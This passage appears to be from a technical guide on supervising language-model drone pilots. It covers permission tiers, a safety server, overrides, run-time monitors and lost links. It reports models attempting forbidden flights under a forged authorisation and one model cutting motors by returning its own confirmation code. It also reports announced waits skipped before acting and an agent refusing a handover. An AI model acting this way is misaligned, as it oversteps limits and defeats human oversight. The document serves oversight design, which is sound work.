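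The countdown must also run in ordinary software, because language models keep time poorly. Ramos Silva and Burke asked models to hold a hover for about ten seconds in 110 simulated flights. The holds lasted from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds, with a median of 8.3, and only 26 flights came within two seconds of the request. In nine cases, a model announced a ten-second wait and issued the command that ended it in the same message, so a supervisor who relied on the announcement would have had no time to object.

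Requiring approval also takes up time and attention. In the core of the DroneServer study, models made 31,073 function calls over 880 flights, or about 35 per flight. Many of these only read telemetry. But if a supervisor of four drones had to approve every call, one short flight by each drone would produce about 140 requests. At five seconds per answer, each drone would spend almost three extra minutes in the air. After approving so many requests, the supervisor would also have little reason to read the next one carefully. Nobody answered requests in those trials, so they cannot show how soon a supervisor's attention fails, or whether it lasts longer under veto.

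An operator can avoid most of these questions by having the supervisor approve a larger unit of work, such as a whole row of solar panels at a stated height. The model then flies freely within the row and requests approval only before leaving it.

### How DroneServer checks a command

Someone has to enforce the permissions, and a model that misunderstands an order may misunderstand its permissions as well. Ramos Silva and Burke therefore treat the model as an untrusted commander. Each request to DroneServer passes through a fixed sequence:

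1. The server authenticates the program that sent the request.
2. It checks the aircraft's state.
3. It assigns the command a *criticality tier*. Reading telemetry is read-only, ordinary flight commands are normal, and cutting the motors is always critical. Circumstances can raise the tier, so that disarming, which switches off the motors, becomes critical in the air.
4. It checks whether the sender has permission for that kind of command.
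5. It limits how often the sender may repeat a request.
6. For a critical command, it returns a plain statement of the consequences and a single-use code. The sender must repeat the request with the code within a short time.
7. It compares height, speed and coordinates with fixed limits.
8. It compares the destination with its own geofence, which works even if someone has switched off the autopilot's fence. It checks a whole mission this way before uploading it.
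9. It checks preconditions, such as whether the aircraft is on the ground or in the air.
10. If the request passes, the server sends the command to the autopilot. It records every decision, including refusals, in a log to which it can only add entries.

When the checking software refuses a command, it names the rule and suggests a remedy so the model can correct a mistake. If the software fails, the command is blocked. In the trials with the forged authorisation, the height limit stopped the order to climb to 5,000 metres.

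The tiers resemble the four kinds of permission, but they do not involve a person in the decision. A confirmation the model can complete by itself does not replace human approval.

Ramos Silva and Burke tested the sequence on a simulated aircraft with 29 hostile or mistaken requests, including expired codes, excessive heights and attempts to switch off a fence. The server was supposed to allow four of them, so that one that blocked everything would not score perfectly. All 29 produced the specified result. But the people who built the server also wrote the tests, and six of the tests reproduce faults that an earlier review had found. The tests show that the server follows its specification in those cases, but they give little evidence of how it would handle attacks its designers did not imagine.

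When telemetry is missing or out of date, DroneServer refuses take-off and new movement but still accepts orders such as land and return. Starting a new movement without knowing the aircraft's position or speed can add energy and make an unknown situation worse, whereas landing usually ends it. Return stays available because the autopilot may still have a good position from its own sensors when the server's copy is old.

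The rule is a sensible default, but an action that reduces energy is not always safe. A drone above a pond or a busy road may be safer holding its position for a few seconds than landing, and the server cannot detect what is below the drone.

### What 110 geofence trials showed

In the 110 core trials, all run in simulation, the models declined the 50-kilometre order 48 times. In the other 62 trials they attempted the flight, and the server blocked every attempt. No aircraft left the permitted area.

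The server's check contributed more than the models' judgement. The models attempted the flight in 56% of the trials, and in those trials an operator who relied on the model's judgement alone would have had an aircraft heading out of the area. The server compared coordinates with a boundary and returned the same result for every model.

However, the trials only repeat one order that clearly violates the fence. They do not test a target just beyond the boundary or a gust that carries the aircraft across it. DroneServer's fence is also flat, so it cannot describe an area whose shape changes with height. One flight on a real ArduPilot quadcopter adds a little support to the simulated result. The server refused a target 30 metres outside the fence, and the drone stayed where it was and landed normally.

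### Letting the system decide when to ask

Fixed permissions suit commands that an operator can list in advance, but in a search for a missing person, the important decisions depend on what the drones find. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) describes CAIRN, which was designed for this situation. A language model, GPT-4o, interprets objects that the drones' cameras detect, and rules determine whether the swarm acts alone, notifies the operator or asks first.

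The main rule compares a proposed action with the probabilities that CAIRN currently assigns to five search strategies, such as following trails or searching the water. It also considers the *entropy* of these probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. In one example from Cleland-Huang and colleagues, searching the region around the last known position has a probability of 65%, every other strategy has 12% or less, and the entropy is 1.61 bits. A drone may continue with the regional search or switch to it, but needs approval to switch to any other strategy.

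In the other example, four strategies have probabilities between 21% and 23%, and the fifth has 12%. The entropy is 2.29 bits, close to the maximum of 2.32 for five options. The drone may switch among the four leading strategies if it notifies the operator, and it needs approval only for the fifth.

The rule gives the drones more freedom when the system is less certain. This makes sense if the purpose of asking is to protect a well-supported plan, because switching between almost equal options loses little. But an operator's local knowledge could also help most when the search is uncertain, so the system has to do more to notify the operator than add an entry to a log.

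When a clue supports one strategy, CAIRN multiplies that strategy's probability by 1 + γ, where γ is the strength of the clue, and then rescales all five probabilities so that they add up to one. A red hat in a lake, matching a lost child's clothing, has a strength of 0.8. In the first example, this clue raises the water search from 12% to about 20% and lowers the regional search from 65% to 59%. The regional search is still much more probable, so a drone has to ask before searching the lake. It would take three such clues to make the water search the most probable strategy.

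A drone may detour for about two minutes to look at a red object in a tree, but if the expected benefit doesn't justify the detour, it puts the picture and location in a queue. Separate language-model agents check a plan for safety, ethical and regulatory problems, and if they cannot agree, the operator decides. Hard safety limits on height, range and battery use apply regardless of the models' output.

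These rules still depend partly on the model they are meant to restrain. CAIRN calculates the strength of a clue from GPT-4o's ratings of relevance and confidence, so a confident mistake can shift the probabilities and keep the system from asking a question. Such ratings can be unreliable. In an example from Cleland-Huang and colleagues, the missing cyclist had a red bicycle, and the model, when asked twice about a blue one, called it relevant only once.

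CAIRN was also slow. Each of its five stages of language-model reasoning took 30 to 45 seconds, so all five would take at least two and a half minutes. Faster models have since reduced the delay, but the other limits remain. Cleland-Huang and colleagues set many of the probabilities by hand and tested the design in a simulation without take-off or collision avoidance. They had not yet established whether the system asks when operators want it to.

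### Monitors that raise the alarm

A *run-time anomaly monitor* watches for anything unusual during the flight and reacts to it. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, combined a fast detector with a slower language model on a real quadcopter. In one experiment, the detector flagged an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground near the landing site, and the drone slowed down. The language model then classified the keyboard as harmless, and the drone sped up again towards its landing.

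A conventional controller flew the aircraft, not the language model, which made its decision without asking a person. The controller kept two recovery plans identical until the language model had answered, so waiting did not rule out either of them. A drone that asks a supervisor a question also needs to keep its options open while it waits. If it continues at full speed towards the object it is asking about, it may lose those options before the supervisor answers.

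Simple rules can also trigger an alarm. *RisConFix* (2025), a system for repairing dangerous autopilot settings, counts a flight as deviating when the drone is more than 10 metres from its planned path for more than ten consecutive readings. Requiring several readings prevents a single bad reading from causing a false alarm, but it also delays the alarm when the drone really is off course. At one reading per second and 5 metres per second, the drone could travel another 50 metres before the alarm. The rule also needs a planned path, which a model that chooses each step as it goes may not have. *RisConFix* sends its alarm to a language model that changes the settings, but an operator who wants human oversight would send it to the supervisor.

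More elaborate monitors catch more faults. *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (2025) combines 44 rules, derived from flight data, with five statistical models that vote. In simulation, this system detected 93.84% of anomalies across six kinds of fault, such as engine failures and heavy wind, with a false-positive rate of 2.33%. That rate would be tolerable if it meant one false alarm in 43 flights, but one in 43 readings, at a reading per second, would mean more than 80 an hour. Such a monitor would also not detect that a drone was flying to the wrong building if the drone was otherwise working normally.

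### A permitted command at the wrong moment

Critics object that fixed limits restrict only the content of a command, but many mistakes involve its timing. The largest group of DroneServer failures supports this objection. In those 20 trials, the model moved on too early, with the height, speed and destination all within the limits.

An instruction can also sound harmless but be dangerous at the moment the drone carries it out. *Defining and Evaluating Physical Safety for Large Language Models* (Tang, Chen and Ho, 2024) tested models on more than 400 drone instructions. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the prompt raised GPT-3.5-turbo's score for refusing dangerous requests from 12.5% to 87.2%. But the models still struggled with unintended dangers, such as an order to take off, fly above a car and land. Those models are now old, and current ones may do better. A fixed limit would still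 have difficulty with this order, because the numbers don't show whether the car will still be below when the drone descends.

The limits on what the model may do without asking should depend on the aircraft's state, as they already do in DroneServer, which treats disarming as critical only in the air. On one real flight, DeepSeek v4-pro took so long to decide that its command to move arrived within 0.67 seconds of the aircraft's own landing. The command was right when the model began working on it, but the server refused it because the drone was on the ground by then. Human approvals should also depend on the aircraft's state. Each approval should apply to one command and expire quickly, and the server should check the state again before it acts.

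State checks also have limits. The 20 early commands came in the mission to fly 60 metres north and then return to the launch point. A server could refuse any new movement until the drone arrives, but the next command in that mission is to return, which must stay available in an emergency. It is better to accept the return command and tell the supervisor that the drone never reached its target. A check can also use the right number but measure it from the wrong reference point. Ramos Silva and Burke report that, five times in their own code, confusion between ways of measuring height turned "20 metres above home" into an order to fly underground.

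The objection therefore holds against limits that ignore the aircraft's state, and against any limit when the danger is something the software does not sense. For example, a server with no camera cannot detect that a crane has started to move. A person who can see the area should approve, or be able to veto, commands whose safety depends on such facts.

### Ten commands for an inspection drone

The solar-farm company could sort one drone's commands as follows. The supervisor approved the row of panels and the height before the flight. The supervisor gives approvals in the control software, using a login that the model does not have.

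| Command from the LLM pilot | Permission | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read telemetry | Free | Does not move the aircraft |
| Hold position | Free | Stops movement and keeps other options open |
| Fly to the next panel in the approved row | Free | A person has already approved the row |
| Return to the launch pad by the agreed route | Free | Waiting for an answer could drain the battery |
| Descend from 15 to 6 metres for a closer picture | Veto | Easy to reverse, but nearer to obstacles |
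| Inspect the remaining rows in a different order | Veto | Low risk, but may conflict with work on the ground |
| Take off | Approval | Adds energy, and can wait |
| Cross the access road | Approval | People may be underneath |
| Land away from the pad | Approval | The model may misjudge the ground |
| Cut the motors in flight | Forbidden | Nobody can undo the fall |

Return is a difficult case because it may be the longest movement of the flight. The company can let the model fly a drone back without asking only if somebody has checked the route for masts, people and the paths of the other three drones. If the return route crosses the access road, the supervisor has to approve the crossing in both directions before the drone leaves, because otherwise a drone on the far side would need permission to come back.

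It is harder to decide whether the model may land away from the pad without asking. DroneServer allows landing commands even when telemetry is stale, which is right when a person gives the order. But a model that chooses its own landing place may pick a service track with a van on it. If the model needs approval, the drone holds its position until the supervisor answers. If no answer comes, the server's low-battery actions bring the drone home or, at the last limit, land it where it is. The drawback is that the drone also has to wait when the model correctly detects a failing motor far from the pad. On a fenced site with nobody inside, a reasonable alternative would be to let the model land after a short countdown unless the supervisor vetoes it.

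The right rule for the descent depends most on circumstances. Descending to six metres is routine above an empty row but not above a maintenance crew, which the server cannot detect. The company can give the supervisor a single "people on site" switch that makes both veto commands require approval. In either setting, the model is forbidden to cut the motors. It might one day correctly predict that a fall would prevent something worse, but the decision to cut them stays with the supervisor and deputy.

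With the switch off, a drone that crosses the road once and returns needs two approvals, one for take-off and one that covers both crossings. Four drones need eight, compared with about 140 if the supervisor approved every call. If a crew arrives and the requests come faster than the supervisor can read them, the company should land a drone before loosening a permission.

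## Building the means to stop the aircraft or take it over

Permissions limit what an LLM pilot may start, but a drone can still get into trouble during a permitted action. The supervisor at the solar farm then needs an override that reaches the aircraft and works. The options range from typing a correction to cutting the motors, and the more drastic ones are not always safer.

### From a correction to cutting the motors

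| Override | What it needs | What it risks | Wrong choice when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the instruction | A working model and time for it to answer | The model misreads or declines the correction | The aircraft is close to an obstacle |
| Pause the model | Software that can block the model's commands | The aircraft still finishes its last command | The last command is the mistake |
| Hold position | Link to the autopilot, position fix | The battery drains; a bad fix causes drift | Another aircraft is approaching, or the fix is failing |
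| Return to launch | Link, position fix, correct home point, enough battery | The route home may cross masts or people | The launch site is blocked or too far away |
| Land | Link, reliable height reading | The aircraft comes down on whatever is below | It is above water, traffic or people |
| Take manual control | Direct radio link, trained pilot with a view of the aircraft or its video | The pilot misjudges distance or direction | The aircraft is too far away to see and the video lags |
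| Cut the motors | A link that reaches the autopilot or the power supply | A certain crash | People are below, or a milder override would still work |

The supervisor can use the options in this table in any order. If a drone is about to hit the maintenance crane, the supervisor should order a hold at once, because typing a correction would take too long. A correction suits mistakes that can wait, such as photographing the wrong side of a panel.

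To stop the aircraft, the supervisor has to send a hold command to the autopilot, because the autopilot keeps carrying out the model's last order even when the model is paused. If the model orders a flight to a point 60 metres away and the supervisor blocks its next commands one second later, the autopilot still flies the remaining distance. On a hold command, a quadcopter hovers, but a fixed-wing drone has to circle and needs room to do so.

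To return, the aircraft needs the right home point as well as a position fix. DroneServer records the launch point when it connects to the aircraft, which Ramos Silva and Burke list as an open defect. If somebody has since armed the aircraft elsewhere, the record is out of date and the server could misjudge whether the drone has come home. Before take-off, the supervisor should compare the home point on the screen with the drone's actual position. The return height matters too, because autopilots commonly climb to a set height before they turn for home.

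Manual control gives a skilled pilot the most freedom, but only while they can tell which way the aircraft is facing. The *emergency procedures* from Freefly Systems, a US drone maker, advise switching to Return if the pilot cannot regain video or sight of the aircraft.

Under the same instructions, cutting the motors is a last resort, to be done as far from people as possible. Ignoring air resistance, a drone that loses its motors at 20 metres hits the ground two seconds later at about 70 kilometres an hour. If it was flying forward at 5 metres a second, it lands 10 metres further on, so the person who cuts the motors has to check the ground ahead of the aircraft as well as below it.

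Cutting the motors can still be right. Sentera's *Emergency Stop*, another manufacturer's guide, lists reasons to end a flight immediately, including a mechanical failure that leaves the aircraft circling and drifting downwind, and air traffic that the crew cannot otherwise avoid. It also lists an emergency on the ground that prevents the crew from monitoring the flight, but recommends a return instead if the aircraft can land safely.

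"Emergency stop" means different things on different systems. On Freefly's aircraft, it cuts the motors, and the operator has to hold the button for four seconds. In FlytBase's *Drone Controls*, an older manual for drone-management software, it makes the drone hover and stop responding to the dashboard until the operator reactivates it. A deputy who learned on a system where the emergency stop makes the drone hover could drop a drone by pressing it on a system where it cuts the motors.

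FlytBase's stop can also end without any action by the operator, because a low-battery or lost-radio failsafe overrides it and reactivates operations. If a language model sent its commands through that dashboard, it might be able to resume flying the drone before anyone had approved. The company should therefore test both what triggers each stop and what ends it.

### Keeping the override independent of the model

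If a stop order has to pass through the model, a fault that makes the model dangerous can also block the order. An order sent straight to the model's safety server avoids this problem but still fails if the server crashes. At least one override should therefore reach the autopilot without using the model or its server, and preferably without sharing a computer, radio or power supply with them.

Ramos Silva and Burke built a chain of four overrides that work independently of the model and let a person make an emergency stop or take over by radio. These overrides depend on different parts of the system. The land and return modes of the server's emergency stop need no confirmation code and can be sent any number of times, but they need a working server. The autopilot's failsafes need neither the server nor the model, and the safety pilot's radio switch needs only the radio link and the autopilot.

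In August 2026 the safety pilot tested the radio switch on two real quadcopters, one running ArduPilot and one running PX4. Each drone was hovering steadily in the netted cage when the pilot flipped the switch on the transmitter, which stopped the drone without involving the server. Both drones fell, and the PX4 drone rolled on the way down but settled upright and undamaged.

These flight tests are some evidence that the switch works, but they cover only the easiest conditions, with the drones under control and a few metres from the pilot. They do not show whether the switch would work at the edge of radio range, near a strong transmitter or after an electrical fault on the aircraft.

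The separation must also keep the model away from the motor cut. In the simulated trials with the forged authorisation, Grok 4.20 cut the motors in all ten of its main trials with its reasoning mode switched off, while the same model with reasoning switched on refused every time. DroneServer's confirmation code did not prevent the cuts, because the model received the code and sent it back. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that the confirmation step belongs on a channel the model cannot write to, which they have not yet built. The solar-farm company can go further and omit the motor cut from the list of functions the model receives.

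An independent channel needs its own protection, because it also gives an intruder a way around the safety server. Before Ramos Silva and Burke closed off their network, anyone on the internet could have commanded their PX4 simulator. Docker, a common tool for packaging software, can also leave open a connection that the computer's firewall appears to block, which they discovered only by testing from outside the network.

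### A monitor that takes over by itself

A person may be too slow to stop a drone that is about to cross a boundary. *Run-time assurance* gives that job to a simple automatic monitor. Nobody can prove that a language model will always choose a safe command, but engineers can analyse and test a small program that only checks distance and speed and then applies the brakes. The arrangement works as follows:

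1. The complex controller, here the LLM pilot, issues commands as usual.
2. Many times a second, the monitor reads the aircraft's position and speed, preferably from sensors that the complex controller cannot alter.
3. The monitor calculates where the aircraft would stop if the backup took over now.
4. While that point is inside the limit by a safe margin, the switch lets the model's commands through.
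5. When the margin runs out, the switch disconnects the model and connects the backup. The backup carries out one manoeuvre that engineers have verified beforehand, such as braking and holding position.
6. A separate rule determines when the model gets control back. For an LLM pilot, the safest rule is to wait until a person releases it.

The system depends on the calculation in the third step. If *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before braking begins and *a* the deceleration, the drone's stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*). At 10 metres a second, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 5 + 20 = 25 metres. If the position could be wrong by 5 metres, the switch has to act 30 metres before the boundary. At half the speed the stopping distance is 7.5 metres, so a speed limit lets the drone work much closer to the boundary.

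ASTM International's standard F3269 describes this architecture. The first version, from 2017, covered uncrewed aircraft, and the 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems in general. The architecture surrounds a *complex function* with a component that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. A developer who follows the standard still has to show that the monitor reacts early enough and that the recovery is safe from every state in which it might start.

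The best-known system of this kind to pass flight tests is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, in service on the F-16 fighter since 2014. Here the pilot plays the role of the complex controller. The system compares the jet's predicted path with a terrain map, and when a crash is imminent, it rolls the jet upright and pulls up. The US Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots. NASA also flew a version on a small drone, with the software running on a mobile phone. These flights are strong evidence for the principle, but the F-16 system deals with a known hazard that has a simple escape. A drone flying among cranes and people may have no single manoeuvre that is always safe.

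DroneServer has some of these parts. Its checks block bad commands before they reach the aircraft, and it automatically orders the aircraft to return after a geofence breach, but by then the aircraft has already left the permitted area. A run-time assurance system would act before the breach, even if a gust was pushing the drone towards the boundary and the model had given no bad command.

A monitor can fail together with the controller if both use the same sensor. On the real ArduPilot quadcopter, nearby electronics heated the barometer, which measures height through air pressure. At take-off the propellers cooled it, and the reading showed a climb that had not happened. The autopilot descended to correct for the false climb, while every height display stayed steady. According to Ramos Silva and Burke, the autopilot, the safety layer and the model all missed the error. A height monitor therefore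 needs a second height sensor, such as a laser that measures the distance to the ground.

### When the radio, ground station and onboard computer disagree

A drone may receive commands from a safety pilot's radio, a ground station and an onboard computer at the same time. PX4 and ArduPilot settle most of these conflicts through the *flight mode*, the setting that determines which commands the autopilot follows. In a manual mode, it follows the pilot's sticks. In ArduPilot's Guided mode or PX4's Offboard mode, it follows movement commands from a computer. To take over, the safety pilot therefore has to change the mode, usually with a switch on the transmitter.

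When the radio, ground station and computer send ArduPilot different mode changes, none has general priority, and the latest valid change takes effect. If the safety pilot switches to manual and the model's server then requests Guided mode again, the server can regain control of the aircraft. This might happen if the model treats the interruption as an error and retries its last command. The company's software should therefore block the model from the moment a person takes over until the supervisor releases it.

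ArduPilot responds to the transmitter's mode switch only when the pilot moves it. If the switch already points to the mode the pilot wants but the ground station has since selected another, the pilot has to move the switch away and back to return to that mode.

PX4 can also let a pilot take over from its automatic modes by moving the sticks, but Offboard mode needs a separate setting for this. Offboard mode also requires at least two messages a second, and PX4 leaves the mode if they stop. A language model that takes one to three seconds per decision cannot send messages that often, so ordinary software has to send them. That software may keep sending the last target after the model has stalled, and PX4 would then detect no fault.

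According to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, most failsafes first make the aircraft hold for a set time so that the user can see what is happening and override the failsafe's response. During this hold, moving the sticks does not return control to the pilot, but changing the mode from the radio or ground station usually does. A safety pilot used to taking over with the sticks could lose those seconds wondering why the aircraft doesn't respond.

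All these rules depend on the firmware version and settings. The company should test them on its own aircraft with the propellers off, by having the model's server, the ground station and the radio send conflicting mode changes in every order. It should repeat the test after each update.

### When the link is lost

"Lost link" can refer to any of several connections, and the autopilot can detect only some of the failures.

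| Broken connection | What the autopilot can detect | What the aircraft does |
|---|---|---|
| Model to host application | Nothing | Finishes its last command or uploaded mission |
| Host application to safety server | Nothing | The same |
| Safety server to aircraft | Missing ground-station messages, if this failsafe is on | Holds, returns, lands or continues, depending on the settings |
| Safety pilot's transmitter to aircraft | Missing radio signal | Usually returns or lands, depending on the settings |

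Both autopilots have a setting that controls how the drone reacts when it loses contact with the ground station, but many versions leave it off by default. The drone may then carry on when the operator expects it to return home. The supervisor should check the setting, then test it by switching off each connection in turn, first with the propellers removed and later in a safe test area.

The autopilot cannot detect that a model has stalled, so other software has to. During the real flights, Ramos Silva and Burke added a watchdog, a timer that withdraws permission to launch if the model takes too long. DeepSeek v4-pro triggered it when the drone was still on the ground 40 seconds after the order to go. In the air, a watchdog could put the aircraft on hold and alert the supervisor.

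Some ground robots use the same idea for the stop control itself. In Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*, a computer outside the robot must keep confirming that it can reach the robot. The stop can either cut power to the motors immediately or have the robot try to stop and sit down first. A drone can copy the regular check-in but not the power cut, which would make it fall. If the check-ins stop, the drone should hold its position, then return or land if they do not resume.

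Ramos Silva and Burke tested whether a drone can continue its flight after losing its connection, using a simulated survey that lasted 37.8 minutes. The survey had sixteen waypoints, extending up to about 555 metres north and south of the launch point and 455 metres east and west. A script gave the orders, with no language model involved. During the survey, the script's program was destroyed and stayed absent for four minutes. The drone completed all 19 mission items, and a second flight of 37.7 minutes gave the same result. Ramos Silva and Burke consider the shorter survey already described better evidence because they recorded it more fully. In that survey, the drone flew on through a gap of 243 seconds, and a new program rejoined the mission when it was 96% complete.

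Each time, the autopilot already had the whole plan, and the server only monitored the mission and applied its battery and geofence rules. This makes the flight safer because the drone still has its instructions if the laptop crashes during a survey.

It also limits intervention. At the survey's speed of 3 metres a second, the drone could have covered up to 720 metres in four minutes, and nobody could have stopped it from the missing program. Closing the program, ending the chat or disconnecting the model does not stop such a mission, so a supervisor needs another connection to the server or a direct link to the autopilot. If the server had also failed, the server's battery and geofence rules would have stopped working until it restarted, leaving only the autopilot's own failsafes and the radio.

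### Where the model runs

Running the model on the drone removes one connection that can fail. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* (2026), by the research organisation GovAI, finds that the most capable models will probably have to run on computers elsewhere and reach military drones over links that an enemy may jam. Smaller models can run on board but have narrower abilities, so armed forces will probably combine the two.

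If current trends hold, GovAI expects that models as capable as today's best will not fit on most drones for at least one to three years. This estimate is only for when drones could carry such models, not for when the models could fly them well. GovAI judges that today's general-purpose models are still slower and less reliable than human drone operators, and recommends that the US military keep training large numbers of pilots.

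Weight and power limit the models that small aircraft can run on board. Ramos Silva and Burke cite a system by Zhao and Lin that ran a 14-billion-parameter model on board. It produced five or six tokens (word fragments) a second and drew up to 220 watts. At that speed, a 50-token command takes eight to ten seconds, even if the model does no reasoning first.

The location of the model also affects what happens when the supervisor loses contact. If jamming cuts off a drone with a remote model, the model loses control too, and the drone finishes its last command or follows its failsafe. An onboard model can keep making decisions that nobody can see or stop. An operator who moves the model on board therefore needs a strict rule for lost contact, such as allowing the model only to continue an approved route home. The autopilot or a separate monitor has to enforce the rule.

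### Letting a model choose where to land

A failsafe with a fixed landing point can be dangerous if that point has become unsafe. If a drone loses its link over a town with little battery left, it may have to land somewhere nobody chose in advance. In *Drones that Think on their Feet*, Ortiz, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) let a model that can interpret images choose where to land.

When an alarm goes off, conventional software estimates depth from a downward-facing camera and marks flat areas that are large enough to land on. The model receives up to five cropped images of these areas and ranks them by how flat they are and whether they contain hazards. It can recognise that a flat surface is a pond or a busy road, which a program that only measures flatness would miss. Laser measurements give the position of the chosen area, and the drone flies there. The model then checks the site again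 from close up, in case a person or vehicle has moved in. If the site still looks safe and the drone is low enough, an ordinary landing controller completes the descent.

Ortiz and colleagues conclude that current models can find safe landing places with acceptable delays, but they tested this only in a simulated city. They used three sizes of GPT-5 to represent models on the drone, on a nearby computer and in the cloud. GPT-5 runs in the cloud, so the smallest version could represent an onboard model's ability but not its speed on a drone's chip.

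The method also assumes that the camera, laser and motors work correctly, although a faulty or hacked sensor may have caused the alarm. The instructions require the model always to return a valid choice. This rule keeps the drone from waiting indefinitely, but at the ranking stage it forces a choice even when every site is bad. The second look can still catch the mistake if enough battery remains to go elsewhere.

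For the solar farm, a short list of landing places that a person has already checked would be safer and simpler than letting a model choose. A model's choice becomes more useful on long routes over places that nobody could survey in advance. Even there, the supervisor's orders and the fixed landing places should take priority, and the model should choose only if a monitor enforces the height and battery limits.

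### The COLA flights

Field trials show how an override works when people are under pressure. Ludwig, Tuohy and Finnigan of Stottler Henke, a US software company, describe four flights of a system called COLA in *Collaborative LLM-Based Agents for Autonomous Multi-UAV Mission Execution* (2026). The US Air Force partly funded the research. One agent based on GPT-4o, the Mission Supervisor, divided a search among three others, each responsible for one aircraft. The aircraft were quad-planes, which take off and hover on rotors but cruise on wings. Each had a safety pilot, who launched it and handed control to the agents at altitude. A human operator directed the mission by chat, and an outside evaluation team observed every flight.

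In the first flight, the handover worked and the three aircraft flew their routes. Each was supposed to return after its final waypoint. In the wind, the autopilot did not register one aircraft as having reached that waypoint, so its return never began and someone had to override it manually. The other two returned automatically.

Ludwig and colleagues count this flight as a success with one exception, although their own criteria required each return to begin without a pilot's intervention. The mistake was to make the return depend on a single event that might never happen. Before a real mission, an operator should fly a test with a final waypoint that the drone cannot reach and check that a time limit or the battery level still makes it return.

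The second flight failed differently. After take-off, the Mission Supervisor declined to accept control and reported that the safety conditions were not met. The team suspected that the aircraft was reporting its altitude inconsistently and changed the code, but the agent declined again in the third flight. When the agent declined, the operator kept repeating the command. Ludwig and colleagues concluded that the system needed clearer confirmations and another way to take control.

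The refusal put nobody in danger, because the safety pilots were still flying. It would be much more serious if an agent flying the aircraft could refuse to give control back. Taking control from a model should therefore never need its agreement. Giving control to a model can reasonably depend on checks, but the screen has to show which check failed and who is flying. A practice run should include a refused handover, so that the operator learns to stop repeating the order, leave the aircraft with its safety pilot and find the cause.

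The fourth flight succeeded after the team refined the safety instructions in the prompt. The operator also made an unplanned request for one aircraft to return early and another to take over its waypoints, and the agents carried it out. But a single successful flight cannot show whether the new prompt corrected a false alarm or made the agent less cautious. To find out, a tester should give the agent a deliberately wrong altitude and check that it still declines.

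### The Alauda accident

On 4 July 2019, the operators of a 95-kilogram drone lost control of it during a demonstration at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. The drone, an Alauda Airspeeder Mk II, was a scale model of a planned racing aircraft. A remote pilot was flying it, and no language model was involved. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) published its report in 2021.

After the remote pilot confirmed that he had lost control of the aircraft, the team operated the kill switch, which was meant to cut power to the motors. It had no effect. The drone climbed to about 8,000 feet and entered controlled airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick Airport. It fell only when its battery ran out, and crashed in a field about 40 metres from occupied houses and 700 metres outside its permitted area. Nobody was hurt.

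The AAIB found that the builders had not designed, built or tested the aircraft to any recognisable standard, and that its workmanship was poor. The operator's safety case, its written argument that the flight would be safe, contained statements that proved untrue. The Civil Aviation Authority had assessed the application and permitted the flights without meeting the operator or inspecting the aircraft. The AAIB made 15 safety recommendations.

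A safety case that relies on a kill switch therefore needs test results showing that the switch works. The test has to use the actual transmitter and aircraft, with the aircraft secured and its motors running. It should cover the greatest distance the aircraft could reach, the heaviest radio traffic and a failed main control link, because the crew will need the switch when something else has already broken. Ramos Silva and Burke's tests in the cage would not have revealed a fault that appears only at long range. The crew should also cut power to each component in turn to find any battery, antenna or circuit that the kill switch shares with the normal controls.

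The operator also needs a plan in case the kill switch fails. If nothing else stops the aircraft, the battery determines how far it can go. A small quadcopter with 20 minutes of charge that flies away at 10 metres a second can travel 12 kilometres, or further with a tailwind. Before the first flight, the company should mark that range on a map, see which airports and towns lie within it, and give the supervisor and the deputy the telephone number of the nearest air traffic control unit.

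## Giving the supervisor the information needed to notice trouble

At Goodwood, the remote pilot knew he had lost control. An LLM pilot's supervisor may not realize anything is wrong if the drone flies smoothly to the wrong row of panels and the model then reports that the inspection is complete. The display therefore has to make such errors visible.

### Six questions and the data behind them

At any point in a flight, the supervisor should be able to answer six questions with a glance at the screen.

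| Question | Data that answer it | Best source | Oldest acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is it? | Position, height, speed, direction of travel | Autopilot | 1 second |
| What is it doing? | Flight mode, current command, airborne or landed | Autopilot and safety server | 1 second |
| What will it do next? | Active target, rest of the route, battery expected on return | Autopilot and ordinary software | 1 second; 5 seconds for the battery estimate |
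| Is that what was asked? | Approved plan beside the active target | Plan that the server stored at approval | A new check with every command |
| Who has control? | Flight mode, sender of the last accepted command | Autopilot and server log | 1 second |
| Can I still stop it? | Time since each override path last answered a test message, quality of the position fix | The links and the autopilot | 2 seconds |

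These ages suit a small quadcopter that inspects panels at 3 metres a second, if the company can tolerate a position error of 3 metres. The limit is the tolerable error divided by the speed, which here is one second. At 10 metres a second, the limit for the same error is 0.3 seconds.

Similar aircraft can differ in how quickly they supply the data. Ramos Silva and Burke found that a request for the position took about 0.13 seconds on their real ArduPilot quadcopter and 1.13 seconds on the PX4 one, so a display that relied on such requests would miss the one-second limit on PX4. At 3 metres a second, the ArduPilot drone would move 0.4 metres during the request and the PX4 drone 3.4 metres.

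The display should show the age of each value, counted from when the aircraft took the reading, and grey out values that are too old, because an old value otherwise looks the same as a current one. DroneServer's telemetry replies did not yet carry a timestamp, though Ramos Silva and Burke plan to add one. They also list an open defect in the function that reports whether the aircraft is airborne. The function subscribes to the data once, and if the stream stops, the function stops responding without reporting the loss.

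Telemetry can arrive even when commands fail to get through, so the hardest thing for the supervisor to tell from it is whether they can still stop the aircraft. The control software should regularly send the autopilot a harmless message that it has to acknowledge, over both the server's link and the direct link, and display the time since the last reply.

### Situation awareness and agent transparency

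A supervisor can have the right numbers on a screen and still not understand them. Human-factors researchers call that understanding *situation awareness*. Mica Endsley described it in 1995 as a state of knowledge about a changing environment, with three levels: perceiving the basic elements, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen soon.

Suppose drone 2 has 40% of its battery left, two rows to inspect and a headwind on the way home. A supervisor who has read those facts has reached the first level. At the second, the supervisor understands that each row uses about 10% of the battery and the flight home about 12%. At the third, the supervisor foresees that the battery will fall to 25% halfway along the second row, when the server will order the drone home with the job unfinished. It would be better to bring the drone back after the first row.

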